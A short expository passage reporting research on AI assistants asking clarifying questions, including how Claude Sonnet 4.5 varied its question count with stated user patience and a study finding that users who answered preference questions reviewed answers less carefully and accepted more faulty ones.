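A model can also adjust how many questions it asks to suit the user's patience. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to answer them, and 124 when they told it that the user was very busy. With 124 questions, it still achieved about two thirds of the improvement (16.7 percentage points, compared with 25.6).

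Asking users questions can also lead them to check answers less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied than the other, but spent less time reviewing each answer, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They accepted more of the correct answers unchanged (76 percent compared with 61), but also more of the faulty ones (52 percent compared with 39).

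Some of this extra trust was justified, because the answers matched the preferences people had just given, while the other group received options picked at random. But people who had answered questions accepted errors more often on topics the assistant had asked about (60 percent) than on topics it hadn't (43 percent). If the same holds for prose, a writer who has just told a model which tone to use may be less likely to notice that the draft is still in its default voice.
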